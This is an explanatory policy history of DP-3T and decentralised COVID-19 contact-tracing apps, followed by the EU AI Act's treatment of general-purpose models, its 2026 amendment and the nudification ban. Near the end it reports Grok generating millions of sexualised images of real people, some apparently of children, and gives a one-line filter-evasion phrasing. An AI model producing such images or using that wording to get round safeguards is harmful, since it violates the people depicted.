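SK(*t*) is the seed for day *t*, and H is a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. The phone derives all of a day's numbers from that day's seed. Anyone who learns Tuesday's seed can work out the numbers for Tuesday and later days, but not for earlier ones. Without a seed, nobody can tell that two numbers came from the same phone.

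### Matching on a server or on the phone

Suppose Ana and Ben sit together on a train for twenty minutes, and Ana tests positive two days later.

In a centralised system, a government server gives both phones their numbers. With Ana's permission, her phone uploads the numbers it has received from other phones. The server matches one of them to Ben's account and warns him. It now has a record of when the two accounts were close together.

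In DP-3T, Ana's phone uploads only her own seed from the first day she was probably infectious. Every other phone downloads it, recalculates Ana's numbers and checks whether it has received any of them. Ben's phone finds a match and warns him, and the server gets no record that they met. Each patient adds 34 bytes to the download, so 10,000 new patients a day would add about 340 kilobytes. After the upload, Ana's phone picks a new seed so that nobody can use the old one to follow her.

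A centralised server can build up a map of who meets whom, including people who never test positive but have been near someone who did. Anyone with access to the server's keys can also link a recorded Bluetooth number to an account. Troncoso and colleagues considered this an unnecessary risk, especially in countries where the police or a future government might want the data.

Matching on the phone also has privacy problems, mainly for people who test positive. Someone with a Bluetooth receiver and a camera could record passers-by, wait for infected users' seeds to be published, and work out which passers-by had the virus. *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020), an early critique, concluded that DP-3T leaked too much about infected users, and cited the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay's argument that decentralisation created new ways to attack privacy. The DP-3T group accepted part of this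 criticism and offered a second version that made an infected person's numbers much harder to link but required larger downloads. So the choice was partly between trusting the government with everyone's contacts and risking that a technically skilled neighbour could identify patients.

### The sequence in spring 2020

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 March | Singapore launches TraceTogether, a centralised app |
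| 3 April | The DP-3T group publishes its design |
| 10 April | Apple and Google announce a joint system that matches contacts on the phone |
| 20 April | Hundreds of scientists warn in an open letter that central storage could allow mass surveillance |
| 26 April | Germany switches from a centralised design to a decentralised one |
| 5 May | The UK starts a trial of its centralised app on the Isle of Wight |
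| 25 May | Switzerland starts a trial of SwissCovid, which uses the Apple and Google system |
| 2 June | France launches StopCovid, a centralised app |
| 18 June | The UK drops its centralised app |
| 19 June | The Swiss parliament passes a legal basis for SwissCovid |

DP-3T split off from PEPP-PT, another European project. According to *Demystifying COVID-19 digital contact tracing* (2020), a survey of contact-tracing systems, DP-3T's founders included several members of PEPP-PT, whose centralised design Germany at first supported.

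Privacy International's *Apple and Google partner to create interoperable platform for contact tracing* describes two steps that the companies planned. In May they would let health authorities' apps exchange Bluetooth numbers between iPhones and Android phones, and later they would build tracing into the operating systems. Only national health authorities could use the system, and their apps had to match contacts on the phone and could not collect locations. No legislature had voted on these conditions, but they were policy in the broad sense that includes an app store's terms.

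France kept to its centralised protocol, ROBERT, which its national computing institute, Inria, had developed with a German institute. Under ROBERT, phones regularly check with the server whether their owner is at risk. The French government wanted the health authorities to control the system rather than two American companies. It asked Apple to relax its limits on Bluetooth, and launched the app without that change.

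Switzerland was the only one of these countries to write the design into a statute. In May its parliament insisted on a legal basis before a national launch. The resulting Article 60a of the Epidemics Act made the app voluntary and barred employers, shops and officials from treating people differently for not using it. It also required the system to process personal data on users' phones as far as possible, and to store on each phone the data it recorded about other people. A later health minister therefore could not have moved the matching to a server just by ordering a software update.

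### Why matching on the phone prevailed

By 2022, more than 40 apps in Europe and the Americas used the Apple and Google system and had at least 90 million downloads in total, according to *Deploying Decentralized, Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2022), a retrospective by most of the DP-3T group. Privacy, working code and the two companies' control of phones all helped adoption, but not equally.

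The privacy argument won over some governments early. Switzerland, Austria and Estonia already supported DP-3T when Germany changed course. The argument had less effect on governments that had chosen a central server. Busvine and Rinke (2020) reported for Reuters, in *Germany flips on smartphone contact tracing, backs Apple and Google*, that Germany still backed PEPP-PT on Friday 24 April, four days after the scientists' letter, but dropped it that Sunday. A senior government source said there was no alternative after Apple refused to change the iPhone's settings. PEPP-PT was also losing members, who criticised its methods and its slowness to publish, so Apple's refusal may have ended a project already in trouble.

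The obstacle was that iPhones normally stop apps from using Bluetooth in the background. A centralised app would have worked properly only with the phone unlocked and the app open on the screen, which people were unlikely to do all day. This limit saves battery and makes it harder for apps to track people. But Apple lifted it for apps that used Apple's own system, so the company could have lifted it for Germany's app too.

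The best evidence of what this meant in practice comes from the UK, which built both kinds of app. NHSX, the health service's digital unit, started a centralised app on 7 March and a second one, for the Apple and Google system, on 6 May. *NHS COVID 19 App* (Gould and Bailie, 2020), a memo to ministers dated 15 June, compared the two apps in field trials.

| Measure | Centralised app | App using the Apple and Google system |
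|---|---|---|
| Contacts detected on Android phones | 69% | 99% |
| Contacts detected on iPhones | 4% | 99% |
| Distance | Average error of about 0.5 metres, on simulated data | Gave only a score based on signal strength |
| Duration | Tended to be too short | Tended to be too long, with 12 or 13 minutes usually logged as 15 |
| Expected to be ready | Early July | Mid-August |

Neither app met the minimum standard. The officials recommended the second because they thought its distance estimates would be easier to fix than the first one's failure to detect iPhones. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, told reporters that "our app won't work because Apple won't change their system" (LBC, 2020). But Australia had published figures suggesting that its centralised app could detect 25 to 50 per cent of contacts involving iPhones, so the UK's own engineering was probably responsible for some of the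 trouble. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2020) also found infighting between agencies and a faulty trial. Even so, an app that missed half of all contacts involving iPhones would not have been worth launching.

Working code mattered least in the UK, where the centralised app was supposed to be ready six weeks sooner than a decentralised one. It probably mattered more in smaller countries. The DP-3T group put its code online for anyone to use and helped launch apps in Switzerland, Germany, Portugal, Belgium and Estonia. But the work on Singapore's app and ROBERT had also been published, so governments that wanted a central server also had something to start from.

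The group's influence on Apple and Google is uncertain. In 2022 Troncoso and colleagues wrote that DP-3T "heavily influenced" the companies' system, and the two designs are very similar. But the companies announced theirs only a week after the first DP-3T paper, which suggests they were already working on it, and other researchers had published similar designs in March and early April. Phones would probably still have done the matching without the DP-3T group. The Swiss statute and the five national apps are stronger evidence of what the group achieved.

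Kingdon expected a solution to exist before its policy window opened. DP-3T was not ready in advance, but it was built from parts that were, because the group required the design to use only hardware and methods that were already available. That requirement is a large part of why researchers could go from an idea to a national app in under three months.

### What the England and Wales app achieved

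The UK's second app launched in England and Wales on 24 September 2020, nearly six weeks later than officials had hoped. Researchers have studied it more closely than most contact-tracing apps, and they think it prevented many infections.

*The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (2021) uses two methods to estimate how many cases the app averted up to the end of December. A model based on the number of warnings gave 284,000, with a range of 108,000 to 450,000. A comparison of neighbouring local authorities with different levels of use gave 594,000, with a range of 317,000 to 914,000. The country recorded 1.9 million cases in those months. Kendall (2021), a co-author, points out in a post, *Impact of NHS COVID 19 app*, that without the app the autumn wave might therefore have been anywhere from 5 to 48 per cent larger.

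The comparison could be misleading if people in areas with many users were also more careful in other ways. An update on 29 October provided an unplanned test of this. It changed the app's settings, after which each positive user triggered 2.9 times as many warnings, and the estimated effect rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. A model that multiplies by the number of warnings would show such a rise almost automatically, but a comparison between areas would not. A general difference in carefulness would not explain why the rise came just after the update.

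Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, extended the model to the app's whole first year. They multiplied five quantities for each day:

- the number of warnings
- the share of warned people who were infected
- the share of their infectious period that remained before they learned of the risk some other way
- how far they reduced risky contacts because of the warning
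- the number of later infections that each of them would have set off

If the app sends 1,000 warnings and 6 per cent reach infected people, it warns 60 of them. If half of their infectious period remains and they cut risky contacts by 60 per cent, the app prevents as much spread as if 18 of them had infected nobody. If each of those 18 would have started a chain of eight cases, the app averts 144 cases. With chains of four, it averts 72. The 6 and 60 per cent come from the studies of the app, but the remaining half of the infectious period and the chain lengths are invented to show the arithmetic.

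Over the year the app sent about 7 million warnings, which the researchers estimated prevented 1 million cases (range 450,000 to 1.4 million), 44,000 hospital cases (20,000 to 60,000) and 9,600 deaths (4,600 to 13,000). The ranges reflect different assumptions, and they are wide mainly because nobody knew how people behaved after a warning. The researchers assumed that the average user cut risky contacts by 60 per cent before the Delta variant spread in May 2021 and by 40 per cent afterwards.

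The data do show that the app warned the right sort of people. On most days, the odds of a positive test were more than three times as high for recently warned users as for others, though some of that gap may exist because a warning made people more likely to take a test. Staff of the UK Health Security Agency, which ran the app, and of Zühlke Engineering, which built it, helped write the paper, but its estimate leaves out some possible benefits, such as users staying at home to avoid a warning. The app probably saved thousands of lives, but the figure of 9,600 deaths prevented could easily be wrong by half.

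### Where apps had little effect

An app can record a contact only if both people use it. If users are spread evenly through the population, the share of contacts the app can detect is roughly the square of the share of people who use it. At the peak in June 2021, 29 per cent of eligible people in England and Wales had contact tracing switched on, which would cover about 8 per cent of contacts between eligible people. In a country where 10 per cent had it on, the app would cover 1 per cent. Users often live and work near other users, so the real shares should be somewhat higher.

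France's digital minister, Cédric O, announced on 23 June 2020 that people had downloaded StopCovid 1.9 million times in its first three weeks. Only 68 users had reported a positive test, and the app had warned 14 people. The trouble with iPhones may have contributed to these low numbers, but France also had few infections that month. The government relaunched the app in October and kept its central server. Tens of millions of people eventually downloaded the new version, many to carry a vaccination certificate. Australia's centralised app had more than 7 million registrations, but the health minister, Mark Butler, said in 2022 that it had found only 17 close contacts whom human tracers had missed. Australian tracers had few cases for much of that time, so few contacts were left for the app to find.

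Matching on the phone did not prevent failures of this kind. Patients had to prove they had tested positive before the app could warn anyone. Troncoso and colleagues reported in 2022 that this step and the follow-up after a warning were the least reliable parts of the system in most countries. Many health services sent patients a code by phone or text message, often late. Estonia used its national health records, but some patients had no accepted way to log in, so they could not warn anyone. Owners of some older iPhones had to wait six months for the app to work.

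In England and Wales, venue check-in, a feature separate from contact tracing, brought many users to the app. Some venues had to record their visitors in spring 2021, and active users rose to 18 million by early July. Then infections surged, and the app sent so many warnings that newspapers called it a "pingdemic". Users with tracing switched on fell from 13.9 million to 10.6 million by late September. In its November 2026 report on testing and tracing, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry also found that the apps were hard to use for people with little access to digital technology, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*.

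### Who should have decided

Critics thought engineers had settled a public-health question. Whether tracers should see a patient's contacts is a choice between privacy and disease control, and elected governments in Germany and the UK had at first chosen differently from Apple and Google. A central record would have been more directly useful to the people telephoning patients' contacts. When the UK changed course, experts warned that scientists would have less data about how the virus spread, according to HuffPost UK's *U-Turn As Ministers Ditch NHS Contact Tracing App For Apple-Google Model*.

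The DP-3T group had deliberately left such data out. Early versions of its paper included a way to send data to epidemiologists, but the group removed it in the version of 25 May. In that version, Troncoso and colleagues argued that an untested technology should do one job, and that Bluetooth records could not show who had infected whom or detect infection through surfaces or lingering air. They also cited European data protection law, which allows a system to process only the personal data that its purpose requires. This legal argument works only if the purpose is limited to warning people. A health ministry that also wanted to study the epidemic could have written a broader purpose into law, though the data processed would still have had to be necessary for that purpose.

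Their stronger reply was about misuse, since nobody can obtain contacts from a server that never receives them. Singapore's government had assured people that it would use TraceTogether data only for contact tracing, but in January 2021 it admitted that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. Supporters also expected people to be more willing to install an app that protected their privacy. The designers were disappointed, because many people still worried about privacy. They could not check what the app did and assumed that it collected data as other apps do.

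The lack of data also made it hard to tell whether the apps worked. Gould and Bailie warned ministers of this before the switch, and Kendall later wrote that the evaluators had "very little data to work with". *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* (Sun, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) had to use a range of plausible values for quantities that could not be measured. In 2022 the DP-3T group conceded that future apps should have privacy-preserving measurements from the start. The England and Wales app showed that this was possible by sending anonymous daily counts of warnings and positive tests, with the approval of Apple, Google and the UK's data protection regulator. Matching contacts on the phone therefore ruled out a central record of who had met whom, but still allowed basic statistics on whether the app was working.

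The designers largely agreed with their critics about the power of Apple and Google. The companies' first version could not add up a person's exposure over a whole day. Developers in Switzerland, Spain, Portugal and Estonia had to work around this, which delayed some warnings by up to eight hours. Troncoso and colleagues wrote that the companies had decided which apps could exist and how they could operate. They called for governments to build their own software skills, and for phones on which the maker does not control every update and notification.

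### After the emergency

Most European countries suspended their apps in the first half of 2022, along with the rest of their testing and tracing. The app in England and Wales closed on 27 April 2023. The DP-3T group had planned for this from the beginning and called it "graceful dismantling". Phones and servers deleted their data after 14 days, so the system soon emptied once patients stopped uploading seeds. With a centralised system, somebody has to decide to delete the accounts and keys, and others have to trust that they did.

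The code remains public, and the group has since adapted the same approach to warn people who were at a venue with an infected visitor. This covers airborne infection in badly ventilated rooms. The slowest parts of the 2020 systems were laboratories that could not send a result to a phone and health departments that had never run an app.

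## The EU AI Act: a law overtaken by ChatGPT and then amended

The European Commission was preparing a general law on artificial intelligence in 2020, and it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Nineteen months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which did not fit the proposal's categories, so legislators had to add rules for the models behind it during negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024, with its provisions scheduled to take effect in stages over the next three years. In July 2026, six days before the main duties on high-risk systems were due to start, an amendment postponed most of them to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028. It also banned AI systems that make nude images of people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026.

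| Date | Legal step | What AI systems could do |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 writes fluent paragraphs but often loses the thread |
| December 2022 | The Council agrees its position | ChatGPT, six days old, drafts essays and short programs for anyone who asks |
| June 2023 | The Parliament adopts its position | GPT-4 has a time horizon of about 4 minutes on METR's tasks |
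| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a final text | Google launches Gemini, which handles text, images and sound, on the day the last round of talks begins |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | ChatGPT starts to hold spoken conversations in real time |
| February 2025 | The first bans apply | "Reasoning" models work through hard mathematics at length before they answer |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models apply | GPT-5, released five days later, has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes |
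| July 2026 | The amendment postpones the high-risk duties | METR has warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours |
| December 2026 | The ban on "nudification" systems applies | Image generators can make realistic nudes from ordinary photographs |

### A law organised by intended use

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by the use intended by the provider, the company that put the system on the market. It would ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. It listed other uses as high-risk, including ranking job applicants, marking exams, and assessing loan applicants and asylum claims. The provider of a high-risk system would have to manage its risks, check its training data, keep records and make sure a person could oversee it. For chatbots and deepfakes, companies and users would only have to disclose that AI was involved. Most other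 software would face no new duties.

The EU regulates lifts, toys and medical devices in much the same way, and the approach suits software with a single purpose, but GPT-3 had no particular purpose. If a firm in Lyon had used it to build a tool for ranking job applicants, the firm would have become the provider of a high-risk system. It would have had to show that the training data was suitable, but only OpenAI knew what the data contained. OpenAI had not designed GPT-3 for recruitment, so it would have had no clear duty to help.

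Officials noticed this gap a year before ChatGPT. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was then chairing the Council's negotiations, suggested exempting most developers of general-purpose systems from the Act. France took over the chair in January 2022 and suggested including them. The Council's position of 6 December 2022 followed France and extended the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that someone might use for a high-risk purpose. It left the Commission to decide later how those duties would apply, and a developer could avoid them by ruling out every high-risk use in its instructions.

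ChatGPT was less than a week old at that point, so it can't be the reason for the Council's text. Before the public had heard of any general-purpose models, specialists had been promoting the idea of regulating them, a process Kingdon calls "softening up."

### What ChatGPT changed

The Parliament had not yet settled its position, so it could still react. On 14 June 2023 it voted by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a text that put duties directly on the developers of "foundation models". These developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks, check their data, measure energy use and register their models in an EU database. Developers of systems that generate text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

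Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in August 2021 for a model trained on broad data at scale that people can adapt to many tasks. The Parliament's definition repeated theirs almost word for word, which shows researchers' influence as clearly as the term "dark pattern" does in California's statute. The final Act replaced the term with "general-purpose AI model".

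Public interest changed the Act's coverage much more than its speed. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. Adding general-purpose models may have slowed the talks, because it gave the Council and the Parliament one more thing to disagree about. The duties on those models began on 2 August 2025, which was 32 months after the release, and by then OpenAI had replaced ChatGPT's original model several times. The Commission could not fine a developer for breaking the duties until August 2026.

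### Grading the developers against the draft

On 15 June 2023, the day after the Parliament's vote, Bommasani and three Stanford colleagues published a test of whether developers already met the requirements in the Parliament's version of the Act. They found 22 requirements for foundation models and chose the 12 that they could check from public information. These covered training data, computing power and energy, the testing and description of the model, and its release to the public. They wrote a scoring guide for each requirement and scored ten models from 0 to 4 on each, for a maximum of 48 points.

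| Model | Developer | Score out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | BigScience, a research project led by Hugging Face | 36 |
| GPT-NeoX | EleutherAI | 29 |
| PaLM 2 | Google | 27 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 25 |
| Command | Cohere | 23 |
| Stable Diffusion v2 | Stability AI | 22 |
| LLaMA | Meta | 21 |
| Jurassic-2 | AI21 Labs | 8 |
| Claude 1 | Anthropic | 7 |
| Luminous | Aleph Alpha | 5 |

Few developers explained the copyright status of their data, and most did badly on energy use and on describing how they reduced risks. Those that released their models openly tended to do well on requirements about data and computing power, while those that kept control of their models did better on requirements about release. Since at least one developer did well on most requirements, the researchers argued that the industry could comply with much of the draft without new inventions. Legislators could use this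 finding to answer the claim that the duties were impossible, as they could use a working prototype.

The scores measure disclosure and are a poor guide to safety. A developer that tested its model thoroughly and published nothing would score badly. The draft was also vague in places, so the researchers had to decide what would earn four points. Still, they had the results ready as the Parliament and the Council began to negotiate, and the final Act relies heavily on documentation. The Parliament's text already did too, so it is impossible to tell whether the results made a difference.

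### Lobbying before the final deal

Developers were lobbying on general-purpose models before ChatGPT's release. In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although someone could use it for high-risk purposes. TIME magazine published the paper in June 2023. Google and Microsoft also wanted the duties to fall mainly on companies that adapt a model to a particular use. They had a point, since only the Lyon firm knows that it is ranking job applicants. But the firm can't examine the model's training data or repair the model, so it couldn't fulfil some of the duties if all of them fell on it.

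The most effective opposition came from governments. In November 2023, weeks before the last round of talks, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties on foundation models with codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were promising developers of these models. Cédric O, who had launched the StopCovid app as France's digital minister, was by then advising Mistral and held shares in it.

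The three governments got part of what they wanted. The final Act kept binding duties but limited the demanding ones to the most powerful models, and it exempted developers of openly published models from some of the paperwork. Mistral's public models at the time were far below the threshold for the demanding duties. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, and some MEPs complained that they had made concessions to protect an independent European competitor.

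### The duties and the compute threshold

The final Act requires the developer of any general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The second duty solves part of the Lyon firm's problem, because the firm can now expect OpenAI to explain what the model can and can't do. Open models are normally exempt from the first two duties.

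Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic computer calculations).

A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text it learns from. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24, or a third of the threshold.

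In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, built from V3 with comparatively little extra training. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model on tests of mathematics and programming, yet stayed well under the 10^25 threshold, which therefore misses some very capable models. The threshold also covers models that are no longer exceptional. When negotiators chose it, perhaps two or three models exceeded it. Eighteen months later, in June 2025, more than 30 did, according to the research group Epoch AI, so it no longer singled out the leading models. Bengio and colleagues point out another weakness, which is that the threshold doesn't count the computing power a model uses while answering.

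There are still good reasons to keep the compute threshold. A developer can work out its training compute before training, so it knows in advance which duties to expect. Capability tests give results only after the model exists, and experts disagree about which tests matter. The Act also lets the Commission correct mistakes by classifying a model that falls below the threshold as a systemic risk, or by changing the threshold through a delegated act without reopening the law. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. The threshold therefore works best as a quick first filter, provided the Commission has enough technical staff to examine the models it misses.

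### Writing the code of practice

The Act left the details of these duties to a code of practice, which gave technical specialists a second chance to take part. Drafting began on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, governments and campaign groups. Thirteen independent experts led four working groups. Bommasani, who had graded developers against the draft law, helped to lead the group on transparency and so helped to write what developers would have to document.

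The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and took written comments on each. Participants had about two weeks to comment on the first, which is manageable for a company with a policy department but difficult for a university researcher in the middle of term. The experts also held separate workshops with the largest developers. The final code was due by 2 May 2025 and came out on 10 July, 23 days before the duties started.

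OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary and has limited legal effect. The explanatory recitals of the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), confirm that codes of practice, unlike formal technical standards, do not create a presumption that a company complies.

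Questions about how to interpret the code remained after it was finished. Commitment 8 requires a developer to divide responsibility for systemic risk among its staff under four headings: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In October 2026, fifteen months after the code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offered a legal analysis of this requirement and a detailed checklist.

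### Late standards and the 2026 delay

High-risk systems were meant to have formal standards. The Act sets broad requirements, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and European standards bodies turn them into procedures and tests. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the matching requirement. Without a standard, a maker of exam-marking software has to decide for itself how accurate the software must be, and a regulator may later disagree.

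In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish this work by April 2025. They missed the deadline. At first they were working from a text that legislators were still changing. They also needed experts from many countries to agree on matters far from the bodies' usual business, such as how to test software for risks to fundamental rights.

In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. The next day, a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause. But on 19 November, the Commission proposed pausing the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems.

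The Commission proposed that the duties begin 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were ready. The Parliament and the Council both rejected this mechanism and chose fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), an account of the amendment by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment, education and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
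| Safety components of regulated products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Legislators were under pressure because the duties would start automatically on the original date if they did not act. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, they had hoped for a deal in April 2026, but a disagreement about product rules delayed it. They reached one on 7 May. The Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. The amendment took eight months, while the original Act took 39 months from the Commission's first proposal to publication. EU institutions can evidently legislate quickly when they mostly agree and face a deadline.

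Supporters of the delay say that applying the duties without standards would have been expensive for companies and protected people unevenly. The reasons given in the amendment's recitals are late standards and guidance, and the slow appointment of national authorities. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who led the Parliament's work on the amendment with Arba Kokalari of Sweden, described the new dates as a matter of legal certainty. Kokalari, who told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button", was more open about wanting to help business.

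Campaigners saw the amendment as a concession to industry. In November 2025 a coalition of 127 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the Commission's wider plan to simplify digital law, which included the amendment. People rejected by software for a job or a loan must now wait another 16 months for the Act's protection, although data protection and discrimination law already give them some rights.

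The delay also permanently exempts more systems. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the start date, it can keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. (Systems for public authorities have to comply eventually.) A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could escape the duties for years, and its maker would have a reason not to redesign it, even if a redesign would make it fairer.

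The problem with the standards was real, so lobbying alone does not explain the amendment. But the Commission shares the blame, because it was also late with guidance and with "common specifications", which can stand in for missing standards. Legislators could also have postponed only the requirements that depend most on technical tests and kept duties such as record-keeping on schedule. The fixed dates were a better choice than the Commission's mechanism. Companies supply many of the experts who write standards, and under that mechanism each month of slow drafting could have delayed the companies' duties by another month.

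### From the Grok scandal to a ban

The Commission's proposal contained no ban on nudification, the use of AI to turn a picture of a clothed person into a nude. Six weeks later, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes to amend the AI Act |
| 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026 | Grok produces an estimated 3 million sexualised images |
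| 9 January | xAI, Grok's developer, limits the editing of existing images to paying users |
| 14 January | X restricts Grok's ability to undress real people |
| 26 January | The Commission opens a formal investigation of X |
| March | The Council and the Parliament each add a ban to their versions of the amendment |
| 7 May | The two institutions agree on a text |
| 24 July | The amendment is published |
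| 2 December | The ban applies |

The estimate of 3 million comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. It examined 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had made and classed 12,995 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The CCDH used an AI tool to sort the images and did not look at users' requests, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Its figure therefore includes both altered photographs of real people and images that Grok invented from a written description. About 23,000 of the estimated 3 million images appeared to show children. The New York Times separately counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days.

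Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok (The Daily Aus, *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*). The EU already had some power to respond under the Digital Services Act. The European Commission announced an investigation into whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to its network (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). But the Digital Services Act regulates platforms that spread content, and many nudification tools are separate apps or websites.

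A new law would have needed a new proposal, which only the Commission can make. Because the amendment was already going through the Council and the Parliament, they could add a ban to it within three months. Legislators also knew that the amendment had to pass before August. The solution was fairly simple to describe and public anger was high, but the policy window also depended on chance, because a suitable bill had arrived before the scandal for quite different reasons.

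### What counts as a reasonable safeguard

The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A second ban covers child sexual abuse material. Users break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. Providers break it if they offer a system intended for this, or if they offer one that can foreseeably and repeatedly do it "without requiring significant technical modification" and that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

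This second test departs from the original Act's reliance on intended use. xAI could no longer defend itself by saying that it never meant Grok to undress anyone. A provider has to consider what people will predictably do with its system. For a general-purpose tool, that is more useful than considering its intended purpose.

The recitals list possible safeguards, and most correspond to a particular stage of a system's design. For an app that edits photographs, they might work as follows:

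- Before training, the developer removes explicit images from the data.
- During training, it teaches the model to refuse requests to undress people.
- When a request arrives, a filter checks the wording and the uploaded photograph.
- Before the user sees the result, a classifier checks the new image for nudity.
- Afterwards, the provider looks for accounts that keep trying, and gives victims a way to report images.

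No provider has to use all of these. The safeguards must suit the system, match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of such images. The provider must also fix failures that it observes or that others report. If it knows that users can get past its filter by asking for "wet, transparent clothes" and does nothing, it is in breach, however good the filter was at launch. The duty will become more demanding as the state of the art improves, without any change to the text, so it is less likely to become outdated than a number such as 10^25. But it gives designers no figure for how many failures are acceptable.

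"Demonstrably" implies testing, and testing whether a system will produce child sexual abuse material means trying to make it do so. The amendment allows such testing only where national law provides a defence for it, so a safety team may be able to run a test lawfully in one member state but not in another.

Open models are the hardest case because anyone can download one and run it without the developer's filters. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, came with a nudity filter that users could turn off by changing a line or two of code, which would hardly be a "significant technical modification". Removing explicit images from the training data is harder to undo, but when Stability AI did this for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, its filter also removed many ordinary pictures of people. Users complained about the results, and the company loosened the filter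 within two weeks. Under the recitals, regulators should consider a system's release strategy when they judge what corrections are reasonable. The recitals don't specify whether a few hours of retraining on a home computer would count as significant.

A provider that offers sexual images of consenting adults must be able to collect consent reliably and show that it has done so, in line with data protection law. A ticked box labelled "I have this person's permission" proves almost nothing. Comparing the uploaded photograph with a live video of the user would provide stronger evidence, but it would work only when users upload pictures of themselves and would involve collecting biometric data.

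The ban also leaves out much of what caused the scandal. The CCDH counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, but the ban covers realistic images only if they reveal intimate parts or show explicit activity. A tool that edits a photo to show a colleague in a bikini without her consent would not break the ban, though other laws might apply. Nobody has published a count of how many of Grok's images would have been unlawful under the new rule.

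### Too hasty or too late

Legislators arguably moved too quickly. The Parliament first voted on the ban just over eight weeks after the Commission opened its investigation, which left little time to settle what "significant" or "adequate" means. The Commission published draft guidelines only on 2 December, the day the ban took effect, and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Guidelines for the Act's first bans, in February 2025, also came late, two days after those bans took effect, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025). Missing guidance was one reason for postponing the high-risk duties, but it did not delay either set of bans.

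The differences between the two cases justify some of this. The high-risk duties cover dozens of uses and require extensive paperwork from companies that may be doing nothing wrong. The ban concerns one serious harm, and large image services already had most of the safeguards on the list. X restricted Grok within about two weeks once it was under enough pressure, so the technology was already available.

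The case that the ban was overdue is stronger. An app called DeepNude was undressing women in photographs in June 2019, almost two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The Collingridge dilemma does not excuse the delay, because legislators knew about the harm while the technology was still crude. They chose to treat deepfakes mainly as a problem of disclosure, but a label saying that AI made a nude image does little to help the woman in it. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to make sharing such images a crime by June 2027, but this too helps only after someone has made one. McNamara argues that the ban stops the images "at source" (quoted in Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

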